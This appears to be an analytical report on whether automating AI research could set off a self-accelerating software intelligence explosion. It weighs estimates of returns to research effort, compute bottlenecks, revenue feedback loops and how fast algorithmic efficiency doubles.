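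Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years for four areas of software. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. This was too little data to determine the exponents, so they began with a very wide range of possible values and used the observed progress to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | *r* from dividing growth rates | *r* from the Jones law (90 per cent interval) |
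|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the efficiency figure behind it is among the roughest. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

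Tadepalli cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who estimated 1.89 for language models, the field closest to the question, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. They estimated 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

### How Eth and Davidson reach a range of 1 to 4

Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* also equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

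Eth and Davidson start from the values for chess and the four fields above, and trust the 1.4 for computer vision most. They add a rough *r* of 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large datasets improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

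They then adjust *r* upward twice. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or making it produce text faster, and this might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Software also gives models new abilities that efficiency measures miss, and counting these might double *r* again. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. A third adjustment lowers it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had growing computing power and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth.

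They give no central value, but the geometric midpoint of the range is 2 before the last adjustment and 1 after it. The adjustments are judgements, so they add to the uncertainty. The upward ones may also count gains without counting the research effort that produced them. If *r* includes progress in fine-tuning, research effort must also include the people who worked on it, whose number may have grown faster than that of other researchers.

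### What the return implies about speed

In another Forethought report from 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden also estimated the return from computer vision. Tadepalli gives their central value as 1.2 and range as 0.4 to 3.6. The future would look very different at the two ends of that range. The table assumes that AI has taken over all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. It also assumes that parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and it ignores physical limits and the time needed to train new models.

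| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

Whether *r* is just above or just below the threshold matters less at first. Even with an *r* of 0.7, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes from more and better chips.

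The return, *r*, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but duplicated work would make either change more gradual. Each doubling takes 2 to the power λ × (1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, where λ is 1 if no work is duplicated and lower if some is. With an *r* of 3.6, that multiple is 0.78 if λ is 0.5, compared with 0.61 if no work is duplicated.

The size of an acceleration depends on how far efficiency can rise before *r* falls below one. At the physical limit, *r* would be zero because extra effort would bring no further progress. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They point out that training these systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which leaves room for improvement.

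### What counts as effort?

Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate shows how much the result depends on the measure of effort. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a logarithmic growth rate of about 0.86. The corresponding rate for efficiency is 0.92 a year, a weighted average of four published estimates. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives 1.07, so each doubling of effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and 56 per cent of the simulated values are above one.

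Other measures of effort give very different results for the same efficiency growth.

| Measure of effort | Growth rate per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| All staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| One-third staff, two-thirds spending on compute | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| The same mix, corrected for falling compute prices | 1.33 | 0.69 |

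The first two rows differ because leading companies started small and grew quickly, partly by hiring people who already worked in AI. The wider count makes sense if companies build on ideas from the whole field, and the narrower one if most important progress happens inside those companies. Neither count measures research effort exactly. Company headcounts, for instance, include sales and office staff, and if those groups grew faster than the research staff, the true return is higher than 1.07.

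The third row uses a calculation by Ho and Whitfill, in which compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and spending on compute grows 3.7-fold a year. When prices change, spending and effort grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues show that subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending gives the same result as weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. The right price index is hard to find because computing power gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. The last row assumes that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, a figure that Tadepalli cites for hardware.

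Cunningham and colleagues calculate an *r* of 1. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so the unknown spending shares don't affect the result. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, *r* would be 2.1.

Their calculation leaves out the growth of AI labour, for which they found no spending data. This mattered little in the past but may matter now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute accounted for even 3 per cent of research spending on average, effort would be growing fast enough to lower the ratio from 1 to about 0.8, unless efficiency were also improving faster. The lower ratio would not prove that returns had fallen, because the extra effort may not yet have had its full effect on efficiency.

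The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, while one efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other three go back to 2012. If efficiency growth has changed since 2012, the ratio combines progress from one period with effort from another.

### Does the effort cause the progress?

Dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a number even if effort had no effect, just as dividing by the growth rate of electric car sales would. Showing that effort matters requires data that include periods when effort grew faster or slower than usual, so that researchers can check whether progress changed in response.

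American productivity data contain few such times. The correlation between productivity and research effort is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they move in perfect step. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are therefore about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They could not rule out that effort had no effect. They also repeated the fit on resampled data 100 times, and λ was negative in 6 of those fits, which would mean that more research slows progress.

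This casts doubt on the measure of effort more than on the idea that research produces progress. Bloom and colleagues knew that effort was hard to measure. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. The estimate becomes fairly precise again if economists assume on other grounds that research drives productivity, and so keep only the repetitions with a positive λ. Among those, the median *r* was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

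The chess data provide better evidence because the amount of testing rose and fell more independently of progress. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of testing on progress (*p* = 0.004). They then fitted the law to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version that included effort as under the version that left it out. The estimated return was below one, but the margin of error includes one. Tests on a chess engine are also closer to computing experiments than to researchers' time.

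Even here, cause and effect could run the other way, since people may run more tests when a project looks promising. The usual remedy is to find a factor that changed the amount of research but could not have affected progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues found no such factor with enough data.

The short records in the other four software fields are harder to defend. Reinforcement learning, for example, has a single average over four years. Erdil and colleagues reply that one observation can still rule out many values of *r*. Their 90 per cent interval ran from 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data, and the data for computer vision narrowed it to 0.82 to 2.42. But a single observation can't test whether the Jones law is the right model. They also found that their starting assumptions considerably influenced the results, so the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals.

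### Would AI labour earn the same return?

All these estimates describe research by people. Applying them to AI assumes that a 10 per cent increase in AI labour speeds up progress as much as a 10 per cent increase in human labour did.

This doesn't require AI to be as efficient as people. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Progress would start more slowly, but a constant inefficiency doesn't affect growth rates, so it leaves *r* unchanged.

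Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more often than people do, which would lower the return. With β at 0.6, a fall in λ from 0.9 to 0.5 would lower *r* from 1.5 to 0.83. This effect can't be seen in the historical ratio, which reflects only the λ of human teams.

One reason AI might do better is that extra copies of a model are as capable as the first ones, whereas researchers who join a growing field may be less productive than those already there. If they are, headcount overstates the growth of research effort and makes the return look too low.

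Historical evidence cannot show which effect is larger, but companies could test it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute research teams get, and note that using AI labour would be cheaper. Running the experiment with both human and AI labour would show whether their returns differ.

### Progress that came from more computing power

Most estimates of *r* count only people, although experimental compute has grown quickly too, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra experiments. In computer vision, the figures imply that the number of researchers grew by about 0.64 a year in log units. If experimental compute grew as fast as training compute has in AI generally (about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 in log units) and made up half of research effort, total effort would have grown by 1.07 a year, and *r* would fall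 from 1.45 to 0.86.

Counting compute as effort also changes the other part of the threshold, the percentage by which effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With the mix of one-third staff and two-thirds compute, *r* is 0.80. If AI does all the staff's work, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency lets the company run 1 per cent more AI researchers, but total effort rises by only a third of a per cent if the number of experiments stays fixed. The reproduction factor is then about 0.27.

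Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. If the number of experiments grew as fast as efficiency, effort would rise by the full 1 per cent and the reproduction factor would be 0.80. They also warn that growth in compute may itself have made some discoveries easy. Each increase in scale let researchers try algorithms that had not been practical before, and on a fixed stock of chips that supply of new ideas would run out.

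## Does a shortage of computing power weaken the feedback?

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they have to test it, and tests need computing power. If AI multiplied research labour tenfold while the stock of chips stayed the same, far more ideas would have to share the same computing power. How much this shortage weakens the feedback depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

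### How well can labour replace compute?

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 0.5 per cent more compute per worker. If the elasticity is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

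Let *L* stand for research labour, *K* for experimental compute and *s* for the elasticity of substitution. If labour and compute have equal weight, the standard formula is

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1) ÷ s

When *s* is 0.5, ρ is −1. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* rises from 1 to 10, research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Adding more labour would shrink the 0.05 towards zero but leave the 0.5 unchanged, so effort can never exceed 2.

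| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Effort gained from a further 1 per cent of labour, starting at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.09 per cent |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 0.36 per cent |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | 0.50 per cent |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none | 0.76 per cent |

The feedback weakens long before effort reaches its ceiling. Suppose AI does all the thinking, its labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and the return to research effort is 3. At the start, 1 per cent more efficiency raises research effort by half a per cent, so the reproduction factor is 1.5. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the factor falls to one once AI labour has doubled. With 0.8 that happens after a 16-fold increase, and with 0.9 after a 512-fold increase. Progress speeds up until the factor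 reaches one, then slows down.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what happens in the long run if AI can do everything human researchers do and compute stays fixed:

- With an elasticity above one, progress accelerates if *r* exceeds one, as if compute did not matter.
- With an elasticity of exactly one, *r* times the weight of labour has to exceed one.
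- With an elasticity below one, progress accelerates only if discoveries get easier as efficiency rises.

They find the last condition implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the acceleration without help from AI.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) apply the middle case to their own estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Labour has a weight of only one-third, which lowers their central value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

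### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. If companies bought much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes.

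The first version measures compute in the usual way, by the number of operations, and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second measures how many experiments close to the size of a leading model a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

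The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. Over the decade, companies shifted spending from wages to compute. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, so by that measure companies seem to have replaced labour with a cheaper input. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because leading models grew so quickly. If companies spent a growing share of their budget on experiments even as the relative price rose, they presumably had no good replacement for them.

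Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They had better data for the first, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer. However, wages, chip performance and model size all changed together over these years, so a regression with 27 observations can hardly separate their effects. The first version's estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different calculation gave 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of one from the original estimate. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 325 times the original effort.

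The weakest data are on research compute. The only available figure came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio was wrong by a constant factor, the estimates would not be biased, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio implies that every company ran the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

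### Could AI researchers work around the shortage?

Because good data on AI is lacking, some researchers have borrowed figures from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an argument by Epoch AI that starts from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights, this elasticity would cap AI progress at about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added. Progress would then slow from that peak, because later discoveries take more experiments. Economic estimates of the elasticity range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

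Time is a further limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries build on earlier ones. Neither the Jones law nor the substitution formula includes this limit. Tadepalli's model, which has separate returns to efficiency and capability, leaves out experimental compute.

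Forethought doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI labour might grow by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but better researchers do choose better experiments and waste fewer of them.

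Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies that suddenly gain workers have too little equipment for them at first, then invent ways of working that need less of it. In manufacturing this can take decades. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, for example by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, or improving the tools around a model instead of the model itself. Compute would be a hard limit only if it constrained all of these approaches.

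The main disagreement is over how large experiments have to be. Better algorithms make up for missing chips only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, rather than from experiments close to the size of the leading model. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms make the experiments and the leading model more powerful in the same proportion, so the experiments get no closer to the leading model. Some improvements may also work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them.

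Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, but algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, because at zero the shortage of experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many researchers joined. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.8, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for part of the shortage.

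Forethought considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely and expects compute to make little difference in the early stages, while AI labour grows up to a thousandfold. That seems too optimistic. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 32-fold if the elasticity is 1 but only about 10-fold if it is 0.83. The lower elasticity also weakens the feedback. After the thousandfold increase, a further 1 per cent of labour adds 0.5 per cent to effort if the elasticity is 1 and 0.2 per cent if it is 0.83. With a return to research effort of 3, the reproduction factor would be 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

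Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Ho and Whitfill think further argument will achieve little without experiments that randomly vary how much compute researchers get. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest such experiments.

### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on running models for users. These figures come from press reports on OpenAI's investor documents, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch also estimated that the final training runs for released models cost only about $500 million in total, based on each model's likely size, the number of chips and the length of the run.

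Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared them with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
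| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The rest paid for generating training data and for training models that the companies never released, as well as for experiments. Chips often sit idle between experiments or during debugging, so final training runs probably took up a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model and related ones, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent.

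A company that is short of computing power for experiments therefore can't gain much by moving chips from other uses. If OpenAI had given up all its final training runs in 2024, it would have had about 11 per cent more compute for other research. If it had also stopped serving users, it would have had about 50 per cent more. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that runs more of them without adding chips may have to run fewer experiments.

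These shares show that companies value experiments highly, but not how well labour could replace them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. This doesn't show that clever researchers can do without experiments, because companies that are behind can benefit from experiments their competitors ran, by learning from published papers and from the leaders' models. For example, Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

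### When better AI pays for more compute

The bottleneck disappears if compute grows in proportion to labour. With ten times as much of both, research effort rises tenfold whatever the elasticity of substitution. Companies have been adding compute quickly. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple the year before.

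Better AI brings in revenue that helps pay for computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The total in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) equals more than 17 years of revenue at that rate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and the money it has raised at $141 billion. To carry out such plans, Anthropic would need its revenue to keep growing quickly or investors to keep contributing. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets have so far depended mostly on investors' expectations.

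Whether this route can sustain acceleration depends on several feedback loops at once. Davidson and colleagues derived a general condition for such cases. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a model with five quantities that build up over time: algorithmic efficiency, data, and the three kinds of compute. Each entry in their matrix is the percentage by which one quantity's rate of accumulation rises when another quantity is 1 per cent larger. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one.

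A smaller example with invented figures has only two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and compute.

| A 1 per cent rise in | Raises the speed of efficiency gains by | Raises purchases of compute by |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Compute | 1.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The 1.3 per cent consists of 0.5 per cent from better-trained AI researchers and 0.8 per cent from running more experiments and more AI researchers. The 0.3 per cent is the rise in revenue from better models, which increases spending on compute by the same proportion.

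If the stock of chips is fixed, only the 0.5 in the first row matters, and growth would slow down. With both loops running, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.03. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and compute by 0.41 per cent, efficiency gains speed up by 1.03 per cent and compute purchases by 0.42 per cent. Each speed rises by slightly more than the quantity it adds to, so both growth rates go up.

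Cunningham and colleagues show that the eigenvalue exceeds one exactly when a sum of three terms does, provided that neither the efficiency of existing algorithms nor investment in training compute and data sustains acceleration by itself. In this example, where the return to research effort is 1, the terms are:

- 0.5, the reproduction factor of software alone
- 0.3, from better models earning revenue that buys more training compute, which makes the next models better
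- 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, from revenue that buys more experiments and AI researchers

The sum is 1.04. If better models raised revenue only half as much, it would be 0.77 and progress would slow down.

The second term involves no AI research. A company could keep the same algorithms, spend its growing revenue on larger training runs, and still produce better models. In principle, this loop could be strong enough to accelerate progress even if AI never contributed a research idea.

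### How acceleration through revenue differs from acceleration by software alone

A company can be below the threshold with a fixed supply of chips but above it when it spends its revenue on more. Only acceleration on fixed chips is self-sustaining. A reproduction factor that includes chip purchases instead measures whether AI progress and the business it supports can accelerate together.

The route through revenue is slower than the route through software, because a company has to sell its models, order chips and find data centres and electricity for them. Improved software can run on chips the company already has. The slower routes may still be more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that software feedback alone would be enough to sustain acceleration, compared with 65 per cent for better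 chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they assume that AI has already automated the research.

Outsiders can also see this kind of acceleration more easily and have more ways to stop it. Chip orders, construction sites and power contracts are hard to hide, whereas a company could make its software much more efficient inside existing buildings. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Investors who lose confidence can also interrupt the loop, even while the models keep improving.

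Money is another limit. One growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but an entire industry cannot. If OpenAI kept tripling its compute spending every year, that spending would grow from $50 billion in 2026 to more than $4 trillion in 2030. Spending that much would require AI to make the whole economy grow much faster, and there is little sign of that yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three.

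Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough, including tasks outside AI research. Under this condition, the speed of automation in the rest of the economy matters as much as anything that happens inside an AI company. For the next few years, however, feedback through a single company's revenue is probably much stronger than feedback through the whole economy, since AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.

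## What can the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency tell us?

Because better algorithms leave little public trace, researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They work out how much of the growth in AI capability comes from larger training runs and attribute the rest to better methods. They usually express the result as a yearly factor or as a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly factor)

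If efficiency grows threefold a year, it doubles every 7.6 months. At sixfold growth it doubles every 4.6 months, and at tenfold growth every 3.6 months.

### Separating algorithms from compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They then assumed that

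capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the gain in capability when training compute grows by a factor of *e*, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating *k* required models of different sizes that shared the same methods. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Their average *k* was 0.168.

Rounded trends show how the calculation works. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. With a *k* of 0.168, compute alone would have had to grow 26-fold a year to produce that rise (*e*^(0.55 ÷ 0.168)). Training compute actually grew about 4.5-fold a year, so efficiency must have grown about sixfold a year (26 ÷ 4.5), which matches the paper's central estimate.

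The result is very sensitive to *k*. Estimates of *k* from the LLaMA families range from 0.12, which gives 22-fold growth a year in the same calculation, to 0.20, which gives 3.5-fold. Including statistical error widens the range to between no growth and 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the lowest *k*, which came from LLaMA 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

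An earlier estimate used a simpler measure of capability, how well models predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Larger training runs contributed more to progress over that period than better algorithms did.

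That study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But companies with more compute may also have better algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, accepts that this could be a serious problem. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho cites Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

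Both studies also miss much of the progress in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to reason and carry out tasks. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process was growing tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho based this judgement on published estimates, case studies and remarks by AI companies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year in 2025.

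Estimates are much higher when they measure the fall in training compute needed to match an existing capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traces the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months |
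| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading models | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, best guess | 10 | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–3 months |

Each estimate in the table measures something different, so the shorter doubling times further down do not show that progress accelerated. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can learn from the leaders' papers and models.

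### Anthropic's account

Outsiders have to guess the training compute of most leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that this total includes post-training.

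Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. From 2012 to 2023, compute contributed more. Kaplan's claim suggests that some outside estimates of efficiency growth are too low. The calculation above would give 13-fold efficiency growth instead of sixfold if training compute had grown only twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

The correction depends on when the overestimates began. If outsiders overstated every model's compute by the same factor, their estimates of growth rates would still be right. But if they were right about last year's model and overstated this year's by a factor of three, they would understate the year's efficiency growth by the same factor.

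Compute can still be important when training runs are small. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. So even if better algorithms account for most of the growth in capability, discovering them may still require ever more compute.

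### Gains that grow with scale

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released in late 2024. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. One possible explanation is that some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much compute small language models needed to reach the same accuracy when trained with and without well-known improvements. Most changes saved less than half the compute, and all of them combined raised training efficiency less than tenfold. The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

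They then compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these results imply that efficiency grew 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold.

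This means that measured efficiency can rise without any new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of modern Transformers relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year if training compute grows about 4.1-fold. These figures imply that

efficiency relative to an LSTM is proportional to (training compute)^0.35

If a company used the same Transformer design every year in ever larger training runs, its algorithmic efficiency would appear to double every 17 months when measured against an LSTM. This growth would stop if the company stopped enlarging the runs, and there would be no growth at all if the comparison were with the previous year's Transformer.

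A growth rate measured while training runs were expanding may therefore overstate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

The size of the effect remains uncertain. Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and the pattern could change over that range. Scale dependence also fits poorly with the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Kaplan's account adds to this doubt, because if recent Claude models advanced the frontier with modest training runs, larger runs can't explain most of their gains.

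### Measuring efficiency with compute held fixed

A company can avoid most of this problem by comparing its new methods with its own recent ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026, it trains a better one with improved algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the efficiency gain appears to be about 3.3-fold.

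To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would also train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small because AI companies probably measure progress every few months. Training compute grows only a little in that time, and both sides of the comparison include older inventions such as the Transformer. This is a good reply to the largest figures for scale dependence, although Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress.

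But even a small distortion could move an estimate across the threshold. In Davidson's example, the logarithmic growth rate falls by about a quarter, from 1.20 to 0.92. The same proportional correction would lower Tadepalli's central estimate of the return to research effort from 1.07 to about 0.81. Estimates that rely on decades-old baselines could need a larger correction.

### Is most of the progress better data?

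Algorithmic efficiency, as usually defined, also includes gains from better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the progress. As Ho summarises the argument, developers used to train models on largely uncurated web pages and now use heavily filtered text, much of it generated by other models and targeted at the tasks developers care about. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

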